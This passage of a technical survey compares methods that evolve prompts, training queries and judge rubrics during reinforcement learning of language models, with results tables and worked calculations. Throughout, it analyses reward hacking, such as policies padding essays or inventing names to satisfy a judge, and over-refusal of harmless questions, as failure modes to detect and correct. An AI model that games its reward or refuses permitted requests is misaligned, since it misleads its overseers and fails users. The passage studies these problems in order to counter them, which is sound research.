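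P²O's extra rollouts don't explain why its score differs from GRPO's. Its search may use up to 10,000 rollouts per epoch, or two per training problem, on top of the six used for training. GRPO scored 54.9% with eight rollouts per problem, the same budget as P²O's, and 54.7% with twelve.

The result on DeepScaler is less certain. GRPO scored 60.5% with six rollouts per problem, 56.4% with eight and 57.0% with twelve. Extra rollouts seem unlikely to lower the score, so the drop suggests that runs can differ by several points for other reasons. P²O scored 64.7%, and its 4.2-point lead over the best GRPO run is about the size of that variation.

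Feeding prompts back into training can hurt performance if the search finds poor ones. When Lu and colleagues replaced GEPA with one round of reflection on each hard problem, the average on DeepMath was 50.4%, below plain GRPO.

### Keeping the prompt or absorbing it

E-SPL's evolved system prompt is part of the final product. The policy performs best with it, and people can inspect and edit it. P²O uses its templates only to produce training data, so its final policy answers questions without a template and comes with no evolved text to inspect.

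The two methods also handle the changing weights differently. P²O stops training while GEPA runs, so all the scores in a search come from one checkpoint, but its templates can be up to an epoch old by the time it replaces them. E-SPL doesn't stop to evaluate prompts separately, but it currently waits for the frozen model to write its edits, and this wait accounts for most of the 20% it adds to the time per iteration.

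Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. If removing a rule no longer lowers a prompt's rating, the policy may have learned to follow the rule without it being in the prompt. Context distillation could then move such rules into the weights and keep the system prompt short.

Fast-Slow Training, from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), also keeps its prompts. It evolves them alongside RL on tasks in code, mathematics and fact verification. It matched the best score of RL alone with 1.4 to 3.0 times fewer training samples, and its weights moved less from the starting policy. The weights need to change less if the prompt carries some of what the policy needs for a task.

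*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training and search, as P²O does. Its search covers the harness, meaning the prompts and the code that controls a model's tools and the information it receives. It doesn't run both at once because the weights would then change during the search. Alternating in small steps scored 5.32 points higher on search questions and 9.16 points higher in mathematics than a full training phase followed by a full harness search.

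In mathematics, searching on the untrained model achieved almost nothing, but the same kind of search worked after a small weight update. A developer who searched only before training would have missed this gain. Prompts were not the main source of the results, though, since restricting WHALE's search to prompts lowered accuracy by 4.15 to 13.00 points across three kinds of task. The reported figures are also each run's highest scores on the test questions, so they are probably somewhat too high for all the methods.

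### What a noisy judge would change

All four methods depend on a program that checks the policy's answers. The correct radius in the sphere problem stays the same throughout training, but a judge can become unreliable as the policy changes, as *EvoRS* (2026) also notes. A judge's score can vary even for the same response. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common setup in which the judge samples "true" or "false" for a criterion and the response earns the criterion's weight for "true". If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.7, the same essay earns nothing for that criterion three times out of ten on average.

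The calculations below, made for this comparison, show what such errors would do to E-SPL and P²O. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. If a share $p$ of the responses under a prompt are good, the share that the judge passes is

$$e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The measured gap between two prompts is therefore $1-2e$ times the true one. With $e = 0.2$, a true lead of five points shrinks to three. With 50 rollouts each and the same coin-toss assumption, the better prompt ranks first about 62% of the time instead of 69%. E-SPL would need $1/(1-2e)^2$, or about 2.8, times as many rollouts to rank prompts as reliably as before.

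TrueSkill can average out random errors like these, but not errors that always favour the same prompt. Suppose the judge overrates long essays, and one system prompt asks for plenty of detail. That prompt would keep winning, so its rating would rise and its uncertainty would fall. The search would then derive later prompts from it, which would make prompt search another route to reward hacking.

The usual KL penalty might not prevent this. If it compares the policy with the reference policy under the same system prompt, a prompt that makes both write padded essays adds nothing to the penalty. Trivedi and colleagues apply a separate KL penalty to their prompter. A version of E-SPL for preference training might need a similar penalty, such as one for moving away from the reference policy's responses under the original prompt.

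P²O would have a different problem, because it looks for successes where they are rare. If all six of the policy's responses to a query were bad, a perfect checker would put the query on the hard list. A judge with $e = 0.2$ would pass at least two of the six 34% of the time, so the query would often stay off the list. GRPO would also no longer receive six equal scores, and it would train on differences that came entirely from the judge's mistakes.

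Context distillation could then teach the policy bad responses. On the 559 problems where every rollout without a template had failed, 14% of the rollouts with templates succeeded. If a judge with $e = 0.2$ had scored these rollouts, it would have passed 11.2% of them correctly and 17.2% wrongly. About three fifths of the solutions that training reinforced would then have been wrong, and about a quarter even with $e = 0.05$. The judge would therefore need its highest accuracy on the queries where the policy fails most often.

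E-SPL seems easier to adapt in one respect, because it depends only on which prompt did better. A judge could compare responses written under two different prompts without assigning absolute scores. P²O would need a new definition of a hard query, since preference data give no fixed line between success and failure.

### The nearest test on preference rewards

No published study appears to have evolved a language model's instruction while also training its weights on preference rewards. Trivedi and colleagues use such rewards but keep the answering model frozen. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) alternates preference training with changes to the training queries, but does not change the policy's instruction.

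The closest test comes from image generation. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator together with a language model that rewrites each request. Some of the rewards come from models of human preference, including PickScore for images and EditReward for edits to existing images. For each request, the system produces eight images, two from the original wording and six from rewrites. GRPO compares all eight. The generator learns from all of them, and the rewriter learns only from the six made from its rewrites.

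Wang and colleagues first tested an untrained rewriter with existing image models. It raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3, which had no RL training, from 22.30 to 22.34, but lowered the scores of two RL-trained models from 23.63 to 23.21 and from 23.33 to 23.13. On some other measures, it helped Stable Diffusion 3 more and hurt the RL-trained models more. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting to the wording of the training requests. However, Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting requests still helped the chat model Vicuna after preference training.

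Joint training raised the generator's score on the editing task from 1.19 to 1.43 with the rewriter and 1.36 without it, so most of the improvement was in the generator's weights. Using an untrained rewriter had lowered the score to 1.01. Keeping some original requests in each training group was important for performance without the rewriter. On a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right places, the generator scored 0.94 on the original wording when two of the eight images in each group had used it, but 0.83 when none had. Like context distillation, this form of joint training makes the model less dependent on optimised prompts.

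The study still doesn't show how much joint training adds under preference rewards. The 1.43 on editing comes from EditReward itself, so a generator that had learned to exploit that reward model would also score well. The study has no generator-only run for editing, and its PickScore comparison is with models that other teams trained. Wang and colleagues compared joint training with generator-only training in their own runs, and found that joint training needed about half the rollouts to reach the same score on the object test. But that comparison used only rewards that software can check, for correct objects and correctly rendered text.

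## Changing the training queries as the policy improves

If the policy writes four equally good or equally bad essays on whether cities should ban cars, GRPO gets no training signal from them, and a new rubric may not help. The developer then needs a different topic, or a version of the same topic that better suits the current policy.

Which queries are too easy depends on the policy. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for queries that were too easy among about 4,000 real chatbot requests. It flagged 8.1% of them for a Qwen3 policy with 0.6 billion parameters, 25.8% for one with 1.7 billion and 40.5% for one with 4 billion.

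The team then trained the 1.7B policy for three epochs, repeating the check before each. By the last check, the model had flagged 53.7% of the queries at least once, and about half of these had seemed hard enough before training. Some of the later flags may be due to chance, because each check used only two responses.

A complete loss of signal was much rarer. Before training, a judge scored eight responses to each query from 0 to 100. All eight scores were equal for only 2.3% of the queries, and were nearly always full marks. But the standard deviation was below 3 points for a quarter of the queries, and differences that small may be mostly noise in the judge's scores.

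### How eva selects and rewrites queries

The method eva, from *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, uses the policy's rewards to decide which queries to develop further. The offline version goes through these steps in each round:

1. The current policy writes six responses to each query, and a fixed reward model scores them.
2. eva computes each query's usefulness from these scores and samples a quarter of the queries, favouring the useful ones.
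3. A language model, by default Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes variations on the sampled queries. It may add a constraint, ask for more depth or more reasoning steps, or write a new query in the same domain.
4. The policy trains on a mixture of 80% new queries and 20% old ones.

From each batch of eight queries, the online version takes the four most useful, writes four variations on each and stores them in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half from the original queries. When the original queries run out, training continues on the buffer alone.

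The usefulness of query $x$ is the gap between the best response and either the worst or the average one:

$$u_{\text{offline}}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i), \qquad u_{\text{online}}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y_i)$$

Suppose four essays on one topic have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and four on another have 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The offline measure is 0.6 for both topics. The online measure is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so it favours the topic on which the policy rarely writes a good essay.

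These gaps are estimates of regret, the reward that the policy misses by not being the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

The paper describes training as a game in which a creator chooses queries with high regret and the policy learns to reduce it. At equilibrium, the policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, which is a sensible aim for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask. Choosing the queries with the lowest rewards instead would favour impossible ones, which have no regret because even the best policy fails on them.

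In practice $\pi^*$ is unknown, so eva uses the best response it has sampled instead. This works poorly for queries that are solvable but too hard for the current policy. If every response scores 0.2 when 0.9 is achievable, the true regret is 0.7 but the estimate is zero. As a result, eva skips these queries, which are the type P²O concentrates on. It also rewrites only queries that had a large gap, without searching for the highest regret, so the worst-case guarantee does not apply to the algorithm.

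### Results of eva in offline and online training

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B as the policy and started with 10,000 training queries from the UltraFeedback dataset. The main benchmark was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries on which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4. Before this training, the policy won 41.3% of the comparisons.

Offline training began with one ordinary round. The second round used either eva's queries or 10,000 new ones from UltraFeedback, most of them written by people. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for DPO and three related algorithms.

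| | After the first round | Second round, new human queries | Second round, eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DPO** | 51.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| **SPPO** | 55.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| **SimPO** | 52.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| **ORPO** | 54.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 |

The paper's headline gain for DPO, from 51.6% to 60.1%, includes the benefit of a second round of training. With DPO, eva beat new human queries by only 0.3 points, though its lead was 6.1 points with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length, eva was slightly behind the human queries with DPO (55.35% to 55.74%). The clearest advantage of eva in offline training is that it does about as well as new human queries, or better, without anyone having to collect them.

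The gains shrank in later rounds. With DPO, eva's next two rounds reached 62.0% and 62.2%. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the queries had become too hard for the policy and that the reward model was less accurate on them.

In online training with RLOO, an algorithm that also compares responses to the same query, the policy scored 52.6% with the 10,000 original queries. It scored 57.3% with eva and the same total number of training queries, which is the fairest comparison for judging what eva adds online. The score rose to 62.4% when eva continued to 30,000 queries, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training on 60,000 mostly human-written queries. The paper doesn't report ordinary training on 30,000 queries, so part of the gain from 57.3% to 62.4% may come from longer training. With an online version of DPO, eva raised the score from 52.1% to 55.0% at 10,000 queries.

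The ablations used offline DPO. When eva chose queries to rewrite at random, the second round reached 57.5%, so choosing by usefulness added 2.6 points. When it sampled useful queries but did not rewrite them, the score was 55.3%, so rewriting added 4.8 points. Rewriting therefore seems to matter more than selection, and the model that rewrites the queries is not given the policy's responses.

Favouring queries with small gaps gave a win rate of only 52.3%. Sampling by any of three versions of the gap gave about 60%, while sampling by the variance of the rewards gave 54.8%. The paper says that variance is only weakly correlated with the gap. With six responses, however, the variance lies between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap, so a query with twice another's gap must also have a larger variance. Part of the 5-point difference may therefore be chance, since a win rate on 500 queries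 has a standard error of about 2 points.

The eva slides, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), leave open which signals other than rewards could identify useful queries. A direct comparison of two responses is one candidate.

### Adding constraints to queries that have become easy

LLM-as-a-Tutor makes this comparison before each epoch. The policy writes two responses to every query, and a larger model, the tutor, reads them. If both are strong and nearly interchangeable, the tutor adds one new requirement to the query and up to two matching criteria to its rubric. Otherwise, it leaves the query alone. For the essay on banning cars, the tutor might require the essay to address people who work night shifts.

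Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. They compared the method with Evol-Instruct, which rewrites every query four times before training and ignores the policy. They also adapted eva to their setup, with GRPO, rubric rewards and Qwen3-8B as the rewriter. The table shows average scores on three instruction-following benchmarks, graded by two models.

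| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained policy** | 49.12 | 52.05 |
| **Fixed queries and rubrics** | 50.51 | 53.54 |
| **Fixed queries, updated rubrics** | 51.04 | 54.24 |
| **Evol-Instruct** | 50.24 | 52.91 |
| **eva, adapted** | 51.04 | 54.16 |
| **LLM-as-a-Tutor** | 51.96 | 55.07 |

Making queries harder without considering the policy was no better than leaving them unchanged. LLM-as-a-Tutor doubled the gain from training on fixed queries, from 1.39 to 2.84 points with GPT-5-mini as the grader, and added 15% to the training time. All the differences are small, though, and each result comes from one training run, so the paper's error estimates cover variation in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

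Evol-Instruct also differs from LLM-as-a-Tutor in how it changes a query. The ablations keep LLM-as-a-Tutor's method of adding constraints and vary which queries receive them. Averaged over three of the benchmark metrics, training with fixed queries scores 42.02 and LLM-as-a-Tutor scores 43.19. Adding a constraint to every query scores 42.13, and adding one to a random 28% of queries scores 42.82. Random selection therefore achieves about two thirds of LLM-as-a-Tutor's gain over fixed queries without using any information about the policy.

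We can't credit the remaining 0.37 points entirely to better selection, because the tutor wrote its constraints from the query alone in the random version but also read the policy's responses in the full method. Another version used responses from Qwen3-8B instead of the policy and scored 42.81, no better than random selection. This suggests that the responses need to come from the policy in training, but confirming a difference of this size would require repeated runs.

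The method can only make queries harder, so it can't fix those that are already too hard. This hardly mattered in this dataset, because no query received eight scores of zero before training. It would matter more with pass-or-fail rewards, which give no partial credit.

### Keeping the query and adding a temporary hint

A hint can help with a hard query without changing what the user asked. *Joint Optimization of Training Data and Policy in RLHF* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such hints in a method called JODP. The policy writes general instructions, called specifications, which JODP adds to queries when sampling responses. The reward model scores each response against the original query, and the weight update leaves out the specification, as in P²O.

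In one example, a user asks where to find the film *A Murder of Crows*. The policy may refuse because it treats the question as a request for pirated copies. Given a specification to be careful but try to respond, it suggests a subscription service. Training can then reinforce that answer when the policy is given only the question.

JODP chooses specifications with a rule called the upper confidence bound:

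$$\mathrm{UCB}(S) = \bar R(S) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n(S)}}$$

$\bar R(S)$ is the average reward under specification $S$, $n(S)$ is the number of times JODP has used $S$, and $N$ is the total number of uses across all specifications. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the rule favours rarely used specifications. With $c = 1$ and $N = 100$, a specification that averages 0.7 over 50 uses scores 1.13, while one that averages 0.6 over 10 uses scores 1.56, so JODP tries the second.

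Averaging raw rewards over a training run would bring back the problem of stale scores. The settings listed in the paper use advantages instead, which compare responses from the same weights.

Researchers have evolved instructions during preference training for language models as well as image generators. Yu and colleagues did this when they trained three models on 2,000 safety-related queries with a learned reward model. They tested the models on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The score is 100 minus both the percentage of harmless requests refused and the percentage of harmful ones answered.

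| | Untrained policy | GRPO | GRPO with JODP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 73.7 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 78.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |

JODP beat plain GRPO with all three models and added less than 1% to the computing time. But XSTest has only 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests, so the 3.4-point gain for Qwen3-4B comes from eight requests. JODP's win rate against the untrained model on general helpfulness was 1.0 to 16.9 points higher than GRPO's.

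The paper argues that prompt optimisation in a separate loop is incompatible with online RLHF because the policy keeps changing. The experiments don't test this, since the comparison runs use a fixed default prompt and no prompt search. A run with specifications chosen before training and held fixed would show whether specifications need to change with the policy.

### What keeps new queries realistic

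A method that rewards difficulty can drift towards requests that no user would make. In eva, the original queries limit this drift for as long as they remain in use. The rewriting instructions also require queries that a person could understand and answer, and that sound as if a real user wrote them. But the usefulness measure does little to prevent the drift, because a contrived query can produce a large gap in reward as easily as a natural one.

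Repeated rewriting can take a request far from the original. In one example from the paper, four rewrites turn a request for C# code for a distributed transaction manager into a request for a flowchart and Java code for managing cloud services.

The paper measures the complexity and quality of eva's queries, but not how realistic they are. Over three rounds, Gemini's average rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.90 to 3.98 for complexity and from 3.18 to 3.73 for quality. The mix of topics also shifted towards mathematics and coding. The improvement on Arena-Hard, which uses real requests, suggests that any drift away from realistic queries did not cancel the benefit. But the paper warns that eva may produce queries unlike those the reward model was trained on, which would make both the rewards and the usefulness estimates less reliable.

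LLM-as-a-Tutor adds constraints to a query without changing its original wording, so the initial request is never lost. Over three epochs, queries gained an average of 0.83 constraints, and only 6% gained three. Kim and colleagues had two language models rate 441 of the Qwen3-8B tutor's constraints. In both sets of ratings, more than 98% were compatible with the rest of the query and more than 96% preserved its intent.

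A constraint can pass these checks and still be artificial. In the paper's main example, the user asks for a friendly email to an employee, mentioning that company policy requires a doctor's note for longer absences. All eight responses got full marks, so the tutor required the email to give the policy's specific name, which the user had never supplied. One response inserted the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" and scored 100, while another told the employee to consult a supervisor and scored 60. The constraint made the rewards differ again, but the model being trained could meet it only by inventing a name or using a placeholder.

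JODP leaves the queries unchanged, so they don't drift, but its specifications can still steer the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not correct a faulty reward. None of the three papers includes a human evaluation of whether the new queries or specifications resemble what users write.

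## How often to update prompts, and how to tell whether training still improves

A developer who changes prompts during training has to decide how often to do it. The methods described so far differ widely.

| | What changes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| **E-SPL** | System prompts | Every iteration (150 rollouts in mathematics) |
| **Dynalize** | Penalties added to a reward model | Every 5 steps |
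| **EvoRS** | Criteria and scoring rules | Every 5 steps |
| **MPO, essays** | Judge prompt | Every 10 batches (640 essays) |
| **P²O** | Templates for hard problems | Every epoch (about 30,000 rollouts with 5,000 problems) |

Kim and colleagues used longer intervals for some of MPO's other tasks, 20 batches for bill summaries and 30 for mathematics. They suggest that future versions adjust the interval to the progress of training.

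Counting steps is a crude way to set an interval, because the policy may change a lot or hardly at all in ten steps, depending on the learning rate and the KL penalty. None of the five methods sets its interval by measuring this change.

### Updating too late or too soon

If the developer waits too long, the policy keeps training on criteria that it has saturated or learned to exploit. If the prompt changes too soon, the policy may not have learned much from the old one. The idealised model of training from *CARE*, with step size $\eta$, shows when this matters. If the score $r_t$ can change from step to step, the odds of response $y^+$ against $y^-$ after $T$ steps are

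$$\frac{\pi_T(y^+)}{\pi_T(y^-)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_t(y^+) - r_t(y^-)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the judge scores an essay with examples 0.1 higher than one without. With $\eta = 1$, twenty steps make the model's odds of including examples 7.4 times as high. But if a new judge prompt reverses the preference after ten steps, the next ten return the odds to where they started. Frequent prompt changes don't cause this problem if each one adds to the standard without reversing earlier parts of it.

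PPO has a further problem because it trains a second network to predict the reward. Suppose this network predicts 3 points out of 5, and a new rubric then gives a weak essay 30 out of 60 and a good one 36. Both essays get large positive advantages until the network adjusts, although subtracting the batch average from the advantages removes much of this error. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing rollouts that the judge scored with the same prompt.

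*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the update interval directly. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for up to 400 steps on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, with one shared rubric for each area. When the rubric was revised every 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 steps, the average scores on seven benchmarks were 54.8, 54.8, 54.6, 54.2 and 54.6. Differences this small could easily come from chance, so the interval seems to matter little within this range. The experiment didn't test an interval as long as P²O's.

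Wu and colleagues also compared pausing training for each rubric revision with preparing the revision while training continued, which left the judge's rubric at most one revision behind. Both versions averaged 54.8, but training took about 146 hours with pauses and 80 without. Preparing revisions during training doesn't reduce computation, since the language models that analyse the rollouts and revise the rubric still process about 2.7 million tokens per step.

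### When to raise the standard and when to leave it alone

Before each revision in AMARIS, language models diagnose the rollouts and summarise the results for the whole step. The system stores the diagnoses, the summaries and every rubric change. GPT-5.1 then reads the four latest summaries and any similar cases from earlier in training, and chooses one of three strategies. A defensive update targets bad behaviour such as padding or needless refusals. A curriculum update raises the standard, but only if the current criteria look saturated and the stored history shows that the policy has mastered them. If neither is needed, GPT-5.1 chooses a maintenance update, which is meant to keep the rubric stable.

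The history can prevent the kind of reversal described above. In one case, a user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin asked whether to double the next one, and the policy refused to answer. The stored records showed that an earlier penalty on all refusals had made the policy too direct about dangerous dosing questions. AMARIS therefore penalised a refusal only when the question was harmless and the refusal offered no next steps, and added a criterion for standard advice with warning signs.

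Wu and colleagues classified 1,200 updates from three runs. Defensive updates made up 53% of the updates in the first 80 steps. Curriculum updates were the most common kind from step 81 to 240, and maintenance updates made up 75% in the last 80 steps. In about a quarter of the maintenance updates, the main reason was to wait and see how a recent change had worked.

Maintenance updates still made 2.5 edits each on average, compared with 2.9 for defensive updates and 3.3 for curriculum updates. Most of the edits reweighted, reworded or deleted existing criteria, and only 49 of the 1,124 created a new one. The rubric was therefore less stable late in training than the name "maintenance" suggests.

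MPO's essay rubrics settled earlier, after the first 5 to 10 of 40 updates, when the average length of a criterion also levelled off. This suggests updating often at first and less often later. For example, a developer could keep MPO's interval for the first ten updates and then revise the rubric only after batches 200 and 300, which would cut the updates from 40 to 12. But *RARE* found that criteria saturated faster towards the end of training, and a new form of reward hacking can appear at any time. A sparse schedule would therefore need extra updates whenever the scores bunch together or the results of a quality check get worse.

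Frequent updates also help little if each one rests on too little evidence. AMARIS's policies averaged 53.1 with a rubric fixed at its first version. Revising the rubric without access to the stored history raised this only to 53.2, while the full method reached 54.8. The history also reduced the number of edits that AMARIS reversed within eight steps, from 118 to 75 over the three runs. Reversals were too rare in either case to explain the whole difference in scores, so the history probably improved the criteria in other ways.

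### Freezing the final rubric

Neither MPO nor Dynalize tested training with the final prompts frozen from the start. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison with AMARIS's final rubric, and *EvoRS* includes the same test. The *EvoRS* method can change the criteria, how a judge scores them, and how the scores combine into a reward. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, and three language models graded the results.

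| | AMARIS, seven benchmarks | EvoRS, writing | EvoRS, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained policy** | 46.3 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| **First version, fixed** | 53.1 | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| **Final version, fixed from the start** | 54.5 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| **Updated during training** | 54.8 | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The results of the two studies differ. With AMARIS, the frozen final rubric provided about six sevenths of the gain from updating, so the rubric's content mattered far more than its timing. With EvoRS, the frozen final version was barely better than the first, and updating made a difference of 5.1 points on role-play.

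One possible explanation is that AMARIS's final rubrics still covered most of what the policy had needed to learn. They averaged about 23 criteria, including some for correctness, safety and known forms of hacking. EvoRS's final reward may have suited a late policy but guided an early one poorly. The tasks also differ, and random variation between training runs could explain some of the contrast.

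AMARIS's final rubric was still built from observations of a policy in training, so a separate search might not have found it. But the result suggests that a developer who trains several similar policies could reuse the rubric from the first run. Wu and colleagues warn that the rubric may transfer less well to other model families.

### The case for a fixed target

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping a different part of RLHF fixed: PPO's value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. Ordinary PPO trains the value model alongside the policy, so the policy learns from changing predictions while the value model has to predict the results of a changing policy. Huang and colleagues call this a moving target.

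Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) trains the value model once on existing preference data and freezes it before policy training. The value model also receives sample questions and answers from a policy to help it predict how that policy would finish a response. On three chat benchmarks, DVPO matched or beat methods such as PPO while using 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time.

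The argument rests on the assumptions that no new feedback arrives during policy training and that the reward for a response does not depend on which policy wrote it. Under the first assumption, a value model that learns from a fixed reward model gains no information beyond the original preference data, so it might as well learn from that data directly.

The second assumption holds for a judge with a fixed prompt, since the same essay gets the same expected score regardless of its source. But the judge's accuracy depends on which essays the policy writes. Huang and colleagues' proof likewise assumes that errors are small on the distribution of the preference data, and the policy may move away from that distribution during training.

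The first assumption fails whenever an update to the judge prompt draws on new evidence, such as human ratings of current essays or a newly discovered loophole. Without new evidence, the assumption does give a reason not to rewrite the prompt, because rewriting it changes the training target without making it more accurate.

DVPO and MPO also do not combine easily. A value model trained for one rubric would predict the wrong rewards after the rubric changed, so it would have to be retrained after each rubric update. A partial solution is to keep the reward fixed between scheduled updates, as EvoRS does, so that the policy has a stable target for a few steps at a time.

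### Rewards from different rubrics

Once a rubric changes, the training reward no longer reliably measures progress. The same essay might get 4 out of 5 under the first rubric and 36 out of 60 under a later one, so its raw score rises ninefold while its share of the available points falls from 80% to 60%. MPO's raw rewards rose during training partly because its rubrics gained criteria and points. Kim and colleagues therefore also plot the share of available points, and warn that differences in reward between runs may not match differences in quality.

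Dividing by the maximum makes the scales equal but not the standards. Let $\bar R_i(\pi_j)$ be the average share of points that rubric $i$ gives to essays by policy $j$. The change between an early stage 0 and a later stage $t$ has two parts:

$$\bar R_t(\pi_t) - \bar R_0(\pi_0) = \big[\bar R_0(\pi_t) - \bar R_0(\pi_0)\big] + \big[\bar R_t(\pi_t) - \bar R_0(\pi_t)\big]$$

The change in average reward combines the policy's progress by the old rubric with the effect of changing the rubric on the same essays. The training log alone cannot separate the two. Suppose the average is 0.60 at the start and 0.62 later, so training seems to have stalled. If the old rubric gives the later essays an average of 0.80, the policy has gained 0.20 by the old standard, and the new rubric scores those essays 0.18 lower.

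Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison by rescoring 1,000 test essays written by one of MPO's policies with seven versions of the judge prompt, from the starting prompt to the fortieth update. Scores generally rose as training progressed. Earlier versions of the prompt tended to give higher scores than later ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the later rubrics detecting subtler flaws.

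The rise is better evidence of progress than the training reward, because a change in the rubric cannot cause it. But the lower scores from later versions show only that those versions are stricter. A rubric that took ten points off every essay would also give lower scores, without being any better at telling good essays from bad ones. All the versions also use the same judge, so a trick that fools it could raise the scores under every version.

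EvoRS uses rescoring to decide whether to change the reward. Every five steps, a language model looks for faults in the current reward and proposes several alternatives. EvoRS then scores the same recent responses with the current reward and each alternative. It adopts an alternative only if it corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones intact and preserves the score differences among responses to the same query, which GRPO needs. If no alternative meets these conditions, EvoRS keeps the current reward.

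In ablations, removing the option to reject all changes lowered the role-play score by 1.8 points and the writing score by 0.2. This supports testing a new prompt before it affects training.

These checks still use the reward's own scores, so they can't establish quality independently. To do that, a developer needs an evaluation that stays the same throughout training and uses a different judge or human raters. The *EvoRS* experiments include audits for hacking patterns that the researchers defined in advance and hid from the designer. On writing, these patterns appeared in 7.7% of the untrained policy's responses, 13.8% after training with the fixed first version and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

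Keeping the audit hidden matters because a measure that influences the rubric becomes part of training. In 51 of its 453 maintenance updates, AMARIS left the rubric unchanged mainly because a score on held-out data was improving. This is a sensible use of the score, but the developer then needs another evaluation to judge the result.

An outside evaluation can also miss problems it does not measure. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a separate evaluator to track policies while they trained on rewards from language-model judges. In one of the better runs, 94% of the policy's responses at its highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The evaluator compared responses on quality, so its ratings did not reveal how alike they had become, but a count of repeated openings would have.

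High variance within a query does not prove that a reward is good either. The method from *DR Tulu* keeps the criteria with the largest spread. In the role-play experiments, its rewards varied more than twice as much within queries as EvoRS's, but the final policy scored 59.6, below the untrained policy's 60.9.

### When judge and policy adapt to each other

If the judge's criteria come from the policy's responses, the judge and the policy can reinforce each other's errors. Suppose the judge slightly overrates essays that open with a rhetorical question. The policy learns to write more of them. Most high-scoring essays then open this way, so the model that revises the rubric uses one as its example of top marks. The judge now rewards the habit explicitly, and further training strengthens it in the policy.

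The one-sided sample verdicts in MPO's ethics rubric may be an example, and *EvoLM*'s pairs of earlier and later responses carry a similar risk.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimising a reward that compresses human aims into a simpler measure. A revised rubric still compresses those aims, so an update may only replace one weakness with another.

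Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They describe a progression in which better models and better rubrics support each other, and its deepest stage is rubrics that emerge from a model's own training. That can only work if the criteria keep some connection to what people value, and agreement between the policy, the judge and the rubric writer does not guarantee this.

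Checkable answers can provide the connection. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a reward model alongside the policy to score the evidence that the policy extracts from long documents. To keep the reward model from deteriorating, the paper trains it only on judgements consistent with the task's outcome. An essay has no checkable outcome, so human ratings have to take its place.

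A developer could collect human-labelled anchors, a fixed set of essay pairs in which people have marked the better essay, and score them again after every change to the judge prompt. Suppose there are 200 pairs and the old and new prompts disagree on 20 of them. If the new prompt is right on only 5 of those 20, it is five percentage points less accurate than the old one on the full set. If the two prompts were equally good, the new one would do this badly only about 2% of the time, so the developer has good reason to reject it.

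Anchors can also show that a prompt has become stricter without becoming more accurate, or that a criterion no longer separates good essays from bad ones. But they can't reveal problems in how the judge scores responses unlike the anchors. For example, if the anchors all come from the untrained policy, there may be none that open with a rhetorical question. The judge could then start overrating essays that do, and its accuracy on the anchors wouldn't change. The developer therefore needs some fresh human ratings of current responses, preferably including the highest-scoring ones, where hacking is most likely to appear.

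The published experiments use few such checks during training. Kim and colleagues used human-written summaries and ethical verdicts only in MPO's final tests, so these could not help correct the rubric during training. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare rubrics without telling it which method had produced each one, and it chose AMARIS's final rubrics in 68% of cases. But GPT-5.1, a related model, wrote those rubrics, so the two models may share biases that people do not have.

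Trying the criteria on another policy is a test that takes fewer resources. The rubrics in *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* also worked for training the larger Qwen3-14B, which averaged 75.8 on the benchmarks without retraining the rubric generator. This suggests that the rubrics had not adapted only to the original policy's tendencies, though both policies belong to the same family and may share weaknesses.

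### Reading prompts for signs of reward hacking

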